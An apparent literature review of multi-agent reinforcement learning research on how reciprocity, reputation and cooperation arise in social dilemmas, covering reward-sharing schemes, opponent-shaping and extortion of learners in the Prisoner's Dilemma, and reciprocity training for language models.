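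Experiments with contracts come closest to a test with hidden identities. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a rule for transferring reward between players, which took effect only if everyone accepted it. Under the rule in Clean Up, a player received up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed, and the other players shared the deduction. The environment made these transfers automatically, so nobody could break the contract.

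Christoffersen and colleagues' agents saw the position and direction of the nearest other player, but nothing that identified it. Even so, groups of two, four and eight earned far more with contracts than selfish agents did without them. Cooperation in Clean Up evidently doesn't require agents to recognise one another if the environment rewards the right player. The researchers didn't compare this with a version that showed identities, so identity could still have helped. An agent that cleans also receives its contract reward whatever it did earlier, so these agents didn't need to remember what others had done.

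### A separate balance for each partner

Identity would matter much more to the agents that Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, call Reciprocators. A Reciprocator keeps a balance B for a co-player. B rises when the co-player improves the Reciprocator's expected return, and falls when the Reciprocator returns the favour. At each step, the Reciprocator receives an intrinsic reward equal to

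B × (its own effect on that co-player's expected return)

Suppose this agent played in a group and had a balance of 3 with player A and −2 with player B. It would gain 3 points by raising A's expected return by 1 and lose 2 by doing the same for B. If it confused the two players, it would reward the one that had harmed it and punish the one that had helped. These balances give the agent a reason to treat the two players differently, which the group average in the anonymous example does not.

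Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators only in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, with one partner at a time. In Coins, two Reciprocators learned to collect mainly their own coins, and a selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator shifted towards doing the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation with a selfish learner rose and fell in cycles. The measure of influence, like niceness, compares an action with what the other player usually does. Once the learner cooperated predictably, its measured influence shrank towards zero, and the Reciprocator began to exploit it.

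Coins may not test memory very well either. Lerer and Peysakhovich held that cooperating in it requires memory, but according to Zhou and colleagues, Khan and colleagues later found that the current board often contains clues to past actions. An agent might therefore respond to its partner's recent behaviour without remembering it, and because it has only one partner, it never has to work out who acted.

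## Can reciprocity survive when the shared rewards that taught it are removed?

Agents that learned to reciprocate while sharing rewards can keep doing so when each is tested with only its own reward, at least in small games and with their weights frozen. The evidence comes from Baker, who trained groups of two to five agents using randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP). In this method, the amount of reward sharing is drawn at random, and agents see only roughly how much they share. Unlike the imitators and Reciprocators, these agents had no reward term for reciprocity itself.

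### The reward-sharing matrix

At the start of each training episode, the environment draws a matrix T with one row for each agent. It uses this matrix to turn the game's rewards into the rewards the agents learn from. With two agents:

r₁′ = T₁₁r₁ + T₁₂r₂

r₂′ = T₂₁r₁ + T₂₂r₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the game's rewards, and r₁′ and r₂′ are the training rewards. Each row of T adds up to 1, and T₁₂ is the weight of agent 2's reward in agent 1's training reward. If T₁₁ and T₂₂ are 1 and the other entries are 0, both agents are selfish and play the original game.

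To fill in the matrix, the environment first divides the agents into groups, with every possible set of group sizes equally likely. Two agents therefore form a pair in half the episodes and are selfish in the other half. Within each group, the environment draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each weight, then divides each number by its row's total.

Suppose two agents form a pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The environment draws 0.9 for agent 1's weight on itself and 0.6 for its weight on its partner, which become 0.6 and 0.4 after division by 1.5. For agent 2 it draws 0.8 and 0.2, which already add up to 1. One round then has these values:

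| | Both cooperate | Only the agent defects | Only the partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Agent 1's training reward | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Agent 2's training reward | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Agent 1 does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, while agent 2 does better by defecting. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. If an agent's training reward gives weight w to its partner's reward and 1 − w to its own, cooperating changes the training reward by 4w − 2(1 − w), or 6w − 2, so the agent gains by cooperating when w is above 1/3.

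For agents in a pair, the random draws put w above 1/3 three times in four. When episodes in which both are selfish are included, an agent has an immediate reason to cooperate in three out of eight episodes. Training therefore includes a mix of willing cooperators and willing defectors, which selfish learners lack.

### Why it pays to watch the partner

Each agent sees only its own noisy reading of every entry in T, including the weights in its own row, along with the noise level of each reading. The environment draws each noise level between 0 and a maximum, σmax, separately for each agent, so one agent may know almost exactly how much the two share while the other has hardly any idea.

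Baker compares this to a team in which only one member knows the task, so the others can do well only by following that member's lead. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know whether its partner is a friend has to judge by how cooperatively the partner behaves.

This can produce reciprocity. Suppose, for example, that agent 1's readings are exact and agent 2's are useless. Agent 2's weight on its partner averages 1/2 if they are a pair and is 0 if they are not, so its best estimate of that weight is 1/4. This is below 1/3, so without further information agent 2 should defect.

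Suppose agent 1 cooperates only when its own weight is above 1/3. If agent 2 sees it cooperate, the two must be a pair. Agent 2's estimate of its own weight then rises to 1/2, and cooperating gains it 1 point a round on average. If agent 1 defects, the chance that they are a pair falls to 1/5 and agent 2's estimate falls to 1/10, so cooperating would lose it 1.4 points a round on average. Agent 2 should therefore copy agent 1, as tit-for-tat does.

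Once agent 2 copies its partner, even a selfish agent 1 has a reason to cooperate, as long as the game is likely to continue. But if selfish agents cooperate too, cooperation no longer proves that the agents share rewards. The example therefore explains how reciprocity can start, but not exactly where training will settle.

Economists had already found a similar effect. Baker cites Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), who studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Rational players would normally defect throughout this game, but they will often cooperate if each is unsure whether the other plays tit-for-tat or simply prefers to cooperate.

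### Two players with selfish rewards

Baker first tested the method in the two-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the test, the agents played exactly ten rounds with selfish rewards and accurate readings. They saw the current round number but not when the game would end.

Unlike the selfish learners, agents trained with RUSP cooperated with each other, and they learned to do so sooner when σmax was higher. They defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had not simply learned to cooperate with everybody. These results are averages over ten independent training runs.

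Baker then varied the noise. When both agents received identical noisy readings, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting. This fits the example above, because a partner's move is informative only if the partner may know something the agent doesn't. When the readings differed but were equally noisy, the agents cooperated with each other, but they often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected.

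Reward sharing without noise could also produce reciprocity, but less reliably, and it never did when agents in a group shared almost equally and knew it. In that case, the weight an agent gave its partner's reward was always close to 1/2 or 0, so the agent rarely faced the intermediate cases in which cooperating is only just worthwhile. Those cases may let agents move gradually from cooperating because rewards are shared to cooperating because the partner reciprocates.

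In this comparison of sharing rules, Baker counted an agent as reciprocal if it defected even one more time against the defector than against the cooperator. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat would defect nine times against the defector and never against the cooperator. An agent could count as reciprocal while responding only weakly to its partner.

### Why cooperation outlasted the shared rewards

Half of the agents' two-player training episodes had selfish rewards, as the selfish test did, so the agents could have learned to reciprocate when rewards might be shared and to defect when their readings showed that they weren't. A conference reviewer of Baker's paper asked why this hadn't happened.

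A likely reason is that an agent knows how noisy its own readings are but not how noisy its partner's are. Even if an agent is sure both players are selfish, its partner may be unsure and may therefore be copying the agent's moves. If the agent then defected, it would lose its partner's cooperation. One of Baker's informal findings fits this explanation. In most of the games, agents performed better in the selfish test when told their readings were highly uncertain, even though the readings were exact.

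Baker also tested the agents without further training, so they had no chance to unlearn reciprocity. The innovators that Eccles and colleagues trained with imitators returned to free-riding when they kept learning among copies of themselves. Two reciprocating agents may be more stable, because each gives the other a reason to cooperate, but Baker doesn't report what happens if such a pair keeps training with selfish rewards.

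### A partner the agent has only watched

Baker's three-player game requires more recognition and memory than the two-player one. At each step, the environment picks two of the three agents at random to play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and all three observe the moves. Episodes last 20 rounds on average.

Each agent has an identity signal of 16 random numbers that all agents can see. The environment draws new numbers for every episode, so an agent's weights can't encode how a particular co-player behaves, as they could in Chicken Coop. The agent has to connect the numbers with each player's behaviour again in every episode.

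In the "hold out" test, Baker replaced one of the three agents with a player that always defected or always cooperated. The agent under test watched until the final round, then met this player for the first time. Agents trained with RUSP and noise showed indirect reciprocity by defecting much more often against the defector than against the cooperator.

Agents trained on selfish rewards never learned any form of reciprocity in this setting, so recognisable partners, visible moves and a recurrent network were not enough to produce it. Agents trained with random reward sharing learned it only when they were unsure how much they shared, and not when they received exact readings of the amount.

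The agents that passed may not have recognised individual players, though. Before the final round, the fixed player always played against the third agent, so the agent under test could have copied the move it had just seen the fixed player make. It might not even have needed to tell the two players apart, because the third agent had also trained with RUSP and tended to return what it received. If the fixed player defected, both would usually end up defecting.

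### Telling two known partners apart

The "prior rapport" test is harder to pass without recognising individuals. The agent under test, A, first plays a few rounds with B, another agent trained with RUSP, to establish cooperation. B then plays against a constant defector while A watches. Finally, A plays against both. A should cooperate with B and defect against the defector.

By then, B may have been defecting too, in retaliation. If A copied the last move it had seen each player make, it might treat them alike. To favour B, A has to remember their earlier cooperation and connect it with the right player.

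Some agents cooperated more with B than with the defector, but not consistently. In the best training runs, A cooperated up to 60 per cent more with B. Only agents that had trained with noisy readings and often played against past versions learned to distinguish between the two at all.

During training, the environment normally replaced each agent with a randomly chosen earlier version of itself 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, both of an agent's partners are current versions in 81 per cent of three-player episodes. These partners have the same network weights and differ only in their sharing weights, their readings and what has happened to them in the episode. If past versions are used more often, an agent more often meets a cooperative partner and an uncooperative one in the same game, so it has more reason to remember which is which.

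Baker later tried negative weights, which make an agent gain when another loses, and found that reputation emerged much more stably. The paper gives no figures for this, but the finding fits the same pattern, since harmful partners also make it more valuable to tell co-players apart.

A reviewer asked whether Baker's test measured direct or indirect reciprocity. The test combines both. Agent A has played with B, so cooperating with B can be direct reciprocity. But A has only watched the defector, so if A defects in their first round together, it must be a response to how the defector treated B.

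### Where the agents kept the record

Baker gave the agents no table of past behaviour or reputation score. Their recurrent memory was an LSTM with 128 units. In the prior rapport test, the weights were frozen, the identity signals were new, and the visible moves could not reveal the earlier cooperation with B. An agent that favoured B because of that cooperation must therefore have kept a record of it in its recurrent state.

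This is good evidence that recurrent memory can hold a simple reputation without a dedicated module, but it is indirect because Baker did not examine the recurrent state or test agents without one. Removing the identity signals or swapping them between B and the defector before the final rounds would also have helped to show how the agents recognised their partners.

The training procedure also had to suit the task. Baker calculated the training signal over sequences of five steps in the two-player game, but used 20 steps in the three-player game so that a reward could reinforce remembering what a player had done earlier. Twenty steps covered an episode of average length, though about 36 per cent of episodes lasted longer. Clean Up agents train on sequences covering only a tenth of an episode, so recurrent memory may not work as well there as it did here.

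### Choosing a partner

Prisoner's Buddy tests whether agents can form lasting partnerships. In each round, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If the choice isn't mutual, the agent that made it loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. Between rounds, the agents have four steps in which they can signal choices without gaining or losing points.

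The best arrangement for the group is two pairs with one agent sitting out, which earns 8 points a round, or 1.6 per agent. But an agent may be tempted to leave its partner. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, she gets 2 points from the new partnership and 1 from Bob.

Selfish agents formed no teams and earned 0 points, even though they could choose partners individually and see everyone's previous choices. A random choice has a one in four chance of matching the other agent's choice, so it loses 1 point on average. Sitting out is safer until another agent reliably chooses back, which an agent can't bring about alone.

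Agents trained with RUSP paired up, and many pairs lasted for nearly the whole episode. Baker reports that pairs were more stable with more noise, though a reviewer of the submitted version doubted that the difference was significant.

Some of this success may come from training in pairs that were assigned shared rewards. Five agents can be split into seven combinations of group sizes, three of which include a pair. When Baker instead had all five agents share rewards in every episode, their partnerships were less stable. The result also provides little evidence about long memory, because an agent can see the previous round and maintain a partnership by choosing the same partner again.

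### Two against one in Oasis

In Oasis, three agents move around a simulated physical world and compete for food. An agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive and loses 100 when it dies. It starts with 20 units of health and loses 1 each step, while the food provides 2.1 to 2.7 units per step, which is enough for two agents but not three. An attack takes 5 units of health from its target. Agents that die wait at the edge of the area for 100 steps before playing again.

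Two agents can survive by keeping the third away from the food, but only if they remain allies. If one is injured in a fight, the other might gain in the short term by joining the third agent when it returns at full health.

Among selfish agents, each agent suffered about a third of the deaths. With RUSP and noise, one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. Baker interprets this as two agents forming a coalition and excluding the third.

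The coalitions were still imperfect. Agents that Baker trained in fixed teams of two and one controlled the food more consistently and earned more. According to the summary of reviews of Baker's submission, mean reward and total deaths looked much the same for every training method. The published version reports that RUSP agents earned more and died less often than selfish ones.

Uneven deaths also don't prove that the two allies recognised each other. An agent that dies returns from the edge, while the survivors are likely to be near the food. If the survivors attacked any agent that approached from outside, the same agent could keep dying even if they didn't remember it. Baker didn't report a test that would rule this out, such as swapping the agents' positions during an episode.

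Training required a lot of computation. Baker used eight graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary processors for about half a day, and 1,000 rounds of training took roughly 3.8 million episodes.

### Clean Up and Harvest

Baker also applied RUSP to Clean Up and Harvest, adding the readings about each co-player to the part of the image where that co-player appeared. The agents reached group rewards comparable to those in earlier work, while selfish agents did badly. But random sharing worked about as well with exact readings as with noisy ones.

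This suggests that the agents may have cooperated without reciprocating. Noise mattered in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it gave agents a reason to respond to their partners, but in Clean Up an agent can't withhold clean water from a free rider without withholding it from everyone else. Baker reports only the group's total reward in these games, not whether agents treated co-players differently according to their behaviour. The clearest evidence that agents did so therefore comes from three agents playing a matrix game within a single episode.

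### Later work without shared rewards

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Baker's experiments. Researchers in 2026 have instead looked for ways to produce reciprocity without giving agents any of their partners' rewards. Weis and colleagues trained agents with varied partners, while other groups changed how agents learn.

Morri and colleagues object that access to other agents' rewards is often unrealistic and builds extra cooperation into the game. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible move, then estimates how good the result would be for the partner by evaluating it as if it were in the partner's place. It adds this estimate to the value of the move when learning to cooperate and subtracts it when learning to defect.

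The cooperative policy alone was easy to exploit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, it scored 0.7 a round against a selfish learner that scored 3.7. When the agent could punish its partner by switching policies, the selfish learner learned to cooperate, and together they scored 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish learners. However, the designers wrote the switching rule, whereas Baker's agents had to learn when to retaliate.

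Morri and colleagues also found that switching helped less in a small two-player version of Clean Up. The selfish learner cleaned more on average when its partner could switch, but the pair earned a total reward of 16, versus 18 when the partner always used its cooperative policy. The results varied too much between runs to show a clear difference, but they agree with Baker's finding that what helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma may matter little in Clean Up.

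Indirect reciprocity is harder to learn, and *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) explains why. An agent's action affects what one player says about the agent, which affects how others treat it later, and their actions affect further reputations. An agent that learns only from its total reward has trouble working out which action caused which part of that reward. In the paper's experiments, several standard learning methods produced policies that treated everyone the same.

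Their own method models the other agents to calculate how a small change in behaviour would affect later rewards through reputation. A selfish agent using it earned 99 per cent of the reward that full cooperation would have brought, with no extra reward terms. But it joined an established population that already acted on reputations, and it could see every player's record. Song and colleagues also gave their agents a separate store for reputations. Baker's agents learned by a standard method, alongside partners that were also learning, and had to remember for themselves what each player had done.

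## What happens when agents remember earlier episodes, or are told whom they face?

Agents whose memory spans several episodes learn to exploit a partner that is still learning, and two such agents can push each other into cooperating. Weis and colleagues produced the same effect within one long episode, but only when agents had to infer a partner's type from its play. When a label identified the type at the start, they defected.

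### A partner that learns between episodes

A learning partner changes when training updates its weights, usually between episodes. An agent whose recurrent memory is reset after each episode can't observe how its own behaviour affected that change. Opponent-shaping methods let agents account for this effect and use it to their advantage.

In the usual set-up, a shaper plays a series of episodes, called a trial, with a naive learner. The naive learner is selfish and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. It updates its weights after every episode, while the shaper updates only after the whole trial, using its total reward. The shaper is just as selfish, but it has a reason to give up reward in an early episode if this makes its partner more generous later.

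*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a shaper in which a meta-policy chooses a new inner policy to play the game before each episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The meta-policy takes both players' probabilities from the last episode as input and sets the shaper's probabilities for the next. It needs no recurrent memory, because those ten numbers are enough to predict the partner's next update.

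In Coins, the policies are neural networks, and M-FOS observes only its partner's behavior. The inner policy's recurrent state resets after every episode. The meta-policy has its own recurrent state. It takes the moves of the last episode as input and passes a summary to the inner policy.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaced the two parts with a single recurrent network, Shaper, whose state lasts for the whole trial. They distinguish "history", memory of the current episode that lets an agent punish a defection, from "context", memory of earlier episodes that lets an agent see how its partner is changing.

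Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, also kept one recurrent state for the whole trial. Their Prisoner's Dilemma trials had 20 episodes of 10 rounds, so an agent could draw on up to 200 rounds with the same partner.

Meulemans and colleagues' main contribution was a better way to work out which moves had changed the partner. In these experiments, a naive learner updates on a batch of 16 parallel games. One move in one game has only a small effect on the update, but the update changes the partner's play in all 16 games. COALA-PG, the learning rule they derived, therefore counts the later rewards from the whole batch. The M-FOS rule does this too, but gives the current episode 16 times too much weight. When they trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, it defected from the start of the trial instead of first encouraging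 its partner to cooperate.

### Extorting a learner

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these shapers learn to extort naive learners. An extorter rewards its partner just enough to make cooperation the partner's best choice and keeps most of the gains for itself. Press and Dyson described a class of such strategies mathematically in 2012.

One strategy from this class cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection), a long game against it gives these averages per round:

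| Partner's policy | Partner earns | Extorter earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.86 | 2.57 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |

The partner does better by cooperating, even though the extorter then earns three times as much as the partner. Against tit-for-tat, a steady cooperator would earn 2 a round. The extorter can return less cooperation than tit-for-tat because its degree of reciprocity, 5/7, is still above the 1/2 that Wolfe and Plotkin showed is needed to make cooperation worthwhile. If it returned cooperation only slightly more than half the time, it could earn almost 3 a round from a steady cooperator. But the partner would then gain hardly anything by cooperating, so it would be slow to learn to cooperate.

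After conversion to the same payoffs, M-FOS's score was 2.98 a round with a naive learner, whose score was −0.28. Two naive learners playing each other earned 0.04 each. The naive learner paired with M-FOS would have done better by always defecting, which can never earn less than 0. Lu and colleagues explain that a naive learner's policy changes only gradually. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating, then kept switching between extortion and outright defection faster than the partner could adapt.

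M-FOS also trained against a partner that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and played the best reply. M-FOS could no longer gain from the partner being slow to adapt, and it settled on a strategy close to one of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, earning 2.58 a round.

### What a longer memory adds

Khan and colleagues compared M-FOS and Shaper with the Good Shepherd, a shaper designed by Balaguer and colleagues that remembers at most the previous round. Each played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a naive learner. Converted to the payoffs used earlier, the averages per round were:

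| Agent | What it remembers | Agent earns | Naive partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | Previous round | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Good Shepherd | Previous round | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| M-FOS | Current episode and the one before | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Shaper | Whole trial | 3.8 | −1.6 |

The Good Shepherd, which did not remember earlier episodes, got its partner to cooperate. The shapers with longer memories earned more, but their partners lost so much that the pair's total fell from 3.4 to 2.2. In this game, remembering earlier episodes helped an agent exploit its partner but did not improve cooperation.

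Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when the partner stops learning after two episodes. The best response is then to stop shaping the partner and exploit its now-fixed policy. Shaper did this and earned 2.4 a round, while an agent without memory of earlier episodes did not adjust and earned 1.5.

In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. When episodes lasted only two rounds, Shaper won 0.5 points a round from a naive learner, but won nothing if the experimenters cleared Shaper's recurrent state between episodes. When episodes lasted 100 rounds, clearing the state made no difference. A long enough episode can therefore make memory of earlier episodes unnecessary, because it gives the agent time to learn what it needs about its partner.

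Khan and colleagues also used a gridworld version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. The larger a player's share of cooperate coins, the more likely it is to cooperate. Two naive learners each earned 5.56 per episode. Shaper and its naive partner did much better, earning 22.44 and 21.49. But the Good Shepherd and its partner earned nearly as much in total, with 16.16 and 24.35.

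In the early episodes of this game, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins, leaving its partner mostly cooperate coins to collect. The partner then received some reward for interacting cooperatively and learned to do so more often. This method also had little to do with reciprocity, since Shaper could have used it without remembering anything its partner had done.

### Why mutual extortion can end in cooperation

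If two copies of the extorter in the example meet, cooperation soon dies out, because each returns the other's cooperation only five times in seven. Even if both cooperate in the first round, each has about a 3 per cent chance of cooperating ten rounds later.

Both agents can now raise their own payoffs by cooperating more. An extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 2, but the partner returns it with probability 5/7, which adds an average of 4 × 5/7, or about 2.86. Training therefore makes each agent more likely to cooperate. As one agent returns cooperation more reliably, the other gains more from cooperating, and the two approach tit-for-tat.

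Two untrained selfish learners can't take this route because they hardly respond to each other. Agents that first learn to extort naive learners have a reason to become reciprocal. When two of these extorters meet, each already responds enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents in roughly this order, first against only naive learners, then gradually replacing these with other M-FOS agents. Pairs of M-FOS agents eventually earned 1.98 a round each, almost the full 2 for mutual cooperation, with policies close to tit-for-tat. In Coins, two M-FOS agents earned 20.6 each, compared with 4.3 for two naive learners. As noted earlier, though, Coins is weak evidence about memory, and Khan and colleagues found that the Good Shepherd even did slightly better in it than Shaper.

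Meulemans and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma simple enough to calculate each agent's expected reward exactly. They first trained agents to extort naive learners, then trained two of these agents against each other, and both became cooperative. Agents that trained with a mixture of naive learners and other shapers also learned to cooperate, even if they almost always defected at first. Agents in a group of only shapers kept defecting against each other. No agent in that group updated its weights during a trial, so none could discover that its behaviour affected what a partner learned.

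The recurrent networks gave the same results. In training, three-quarters of their partners were naive learners and the rest were other shapers. After training with COALA-PG, the shapers cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners. Shapers trained without naive learners, or with the M-FOS rule, defected against one another.

These agents had no identity signal. They treated the two kinds of partner differently, so they must have recognised each kind from its play.

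Meulemans and colleagues also tested LOLA, an older shaping method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent needs no memory of earlier episodes, because it chooses each update by calculating how its partner's weights would change over upcoming updates. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few updates ahead. When they looked 20 updates ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

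The agent's calculation starts from the partner's current policy and assumes the partner then learns naively. After a few updates, the imagined partner still resembles the real one, so the agent is in effect training against another extorter. After 20 updates, the imagined partner has become an ordinary naive learner, and extorting it looks profitable. Adding an ordinary update against the real partner's current policy improved the agents' rewards, as expected from this explanation.

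Meulemans and colleagues then tried CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a grid of only 20 cells, all visible to both players. Trials lasted five episodes of 64 steps. Shapers trained with COALA-PG earned more when playing each other than shapers trained with other rules did. They also divided the cleaning more evenly and fired less often at each other with a beam that freezes its target. This extends the result to a sequential social dilemma, but with only one co-player. An agent can therefore punish its partner by not cleaning, without hurting anyone else, and it always knows who is responsible for the pollution.

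### One long game with an unknown opponent

Weis and colleagues showed that cooperation could arise in a similar way without trials, shapers or a separate group of naive learners. Their agents played single 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs half those used earlier.

Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, defined by five probabilities of cooperating that the experimenters drew at random between 0 and 1 for each opponent. The agents received no signal of an opponent's identity, so they had to infer its strategy from the history of the current game, without any change to their weights (in-context inference).

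The experimenters used two learning algorithms. One, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard method that makes moves more likely if they turn out better than the agent expected. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), was new. A PPI agent learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves, its opponent's moves and the rewards. Before each move, it uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value Q of cooperating and of defecting. It then chooses with

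probability of a move ∝ p × exp(βQ)

where p is the probability that the network predicted for that move and β is 0.01. If one move looks 10 points better than the other, its odds rise by about 10 per cent. After 20,000 games, the experimenters retrained the network on all the games so far, so that the improved choices became its new predictions. They repeated this 30 times.

With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another, on average over ten training runs. The experimenters then made two changes separately:

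| Training condition | How learners played with each other |
|---|---|
| Mixed opponents, no labels | Cooperated |
| Mixed opponents, with labels | Defected |
| Only another learner as opponent | Defected |

The label was the list of ten numbers described earlier.

### How the agents came to cooperate

To find out why the mixed opponents led to cooperation, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.

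Next they froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Although the frozen agent's weights were fixed, it still adapted to its opponent from round to round, which made it vulnerable in the same way as a naive learner. The extorter's earnings, converted to the earlier payoffs, were about 1.8 a round with PPI and 2.5 with A2C.

Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other as the game went on, and training reinforced this behaviour. Agents trained with PPI moved steadily towards cooperation, while those trained with A2C moved towards it at first but in some runs later collapsed into mutual defection. The evidence for the last stage of the explanation is therefore stronger for PPI, although A2C agents did reach cooperation when they trained with mixed opponents throughout.

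In the full experiment, a single agent plays both roles. It adapts quickly within a game, so others can extort it, and as its weights change slowly over training, it learns to extort others. Partway through training, agents with either algorithm tried to extort each other in the early rounds and then cooperated more. They defected heavily once they had worked out that they faced a fixed opponent that did not reciprocate. Their cooperation therefore depended on the opponent's past actions, although they had no way of knowing its identity.

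### Why labels led to defection

An agent that is not told whom it faces has to keep tracking its opponent's behavior, because half its opponents play fixed strategies, each of which calls for a different response. The agent therefore becomes responsive to everyone, including other learners, which gives its partner an incentive to reciprocate.

Suppose a partner cooperates for ten rounds while it works out the agent's strategy, then plays the best reply for the other 90. With the earlier payoffs, an agent that always defects earns 40 in the first ten rounds and nothing afterwards. An agent that plays the extortion strategy earns about 257 over the whole game, because its partner keeps cooperating. Any strategy that rewards cooperation enough will do far better than always defecting.

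With labels, the agent doesn't need to infer anything. If the opponent is fixed, the label contains its strategy. If the label is all zeros, the opponent is another learner, and the network can learn a separate policy for that case. That policy never faces a fixed opponent, so training doesn't make it responsive. Two learners who see each other's labels are therefore like two selfish learners trained only with each other, and they defect for the same reason.

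Removing the fixed opponents has the same effect, because the agent then has no need to adapt and its partner has nothing to shape.

Agents can cooperate even when they can tell different kinds of partner apart. The recurrent agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained distinguished naive learners from other shapers, and still cooperated with the shapers. They recognised a partner's type from its moves, so a partner could affect how they treated it by playing differently. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, the label was there before the first move, and the partner couldn't change it.

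The label comparison doesn't fully isolate this cause, however, because the labels revealed both which opponents were learners and what strategy each fixed opponent used. Either piece of information could have caused the defection. A one-digit label that marked learners without revealing the fixed strategies would separate the two. If agents still defected against one another, knowing that they faced a learner was enough to undo cooperation. If they cooperated, the more likely explanation would be that agents need practice at in-context inference.

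The comparison without fixed opponents has a similar complication for PPI. The experimenters normally pretrained the PPI network on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, but in this condition they used games of random moves instead. The PPI agents therefore lost both the varied opponents and the pretraining on how strategies respond. A2C agents had no such pretraining and also ended up defecting, so removing the fixed opponents probably had an effect of its own.

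### A type is not a name

Unlike most identity signals, Weis and colleagues' label describes how the opponent will play, or at least the opponent's type. A colour or a number helps only if the agent can connect it with the partner's past behaviour.

Baker's three-player experiments show that a signal identifying other players can be compatible with reciprocity, at least when the identifying numbers change every episode, so that training can't attach a fixed policy to any of them.

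A permanent number is riskier, because an agent can learn a separate policy for each opponent and stop responding to what that opponent does. This may be why adding an index to the opponent's last move reduced cooperation in Son and colleagues' experiments. It would also fit the dominance hierarchies that Rachum and colleagues observed, in which agents treated newcomers the same way as the previous holder of their number. Neither study tested this explanation. It predicts that an identity signal should help cooperation when agents need it to look up a partner's recent behaviour, and harm it when the signal lets them decide in advance how to treat a partner.

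The two-player game also leaves out the main use of an identity signal, which is to tell several partners apart. In a group of five, an agent without a signal would have to adapt to a mixture of four players' behaviour. It might learn that cooperation is beneficial on average, but it couldn't reward the particular players who cooperated. Hiding identities could therefore weaken the adaptation that it protected in the two-player game.

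Varied opponents would also be harder to produce in a larger game. Five random numbers give a complete strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and some of those strategies will reciprocate by chance. A neural network with random weights would mostly wander in Clean Up. Experimenters would have to train or script players that clean, free-ride or respond to others, and the experimenters' choice of players might largely determine what the agents learned.

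No published experiment appears to have repeated the label comparison in a gridworld or with more than two players. Research on shaping in games with hidden information has had mixed results. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that influences opponents' beliefs instead of their weights. It could improve behaviour in controlled games that mix cooperation and competition. In richer games with secret roles, its success depended heavily on how accurately the agent estimated future reward and on the strength of the shaping signal.

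### Language models with the whole game in view

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models by reinforcement learning in three two-player games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they called the moves A and B so that the models wouldn't simply recognise the game. All the models cooperated at least some of the time at first, but ordinary training on their own rewards made them defect. This happened even though large language models have learned about human social behaviour from text and can read a record of earlier rounds in their prompts, which might seem to make them more likely to reciprocate.

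The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which builds reciprocity into the learning rule. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

A¹ₜ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's earlier advantages) × A²ₜ

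A² is the partner's advantage from the current round, and β sets the strength of the new term. When recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive and training reinforces moves that help the partner; when they have gone badly, it reinforces moves that hurt the partner. The calculation requires the partner's advantages during training, but the trained model plays using only its own observations.

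Models trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues then removed parts of the method, with these average rewards per round:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Dividing items without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 |
| Without earlier versions of the agent as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 |
| Without the reciprocity term | 1.0 | 83.5 |

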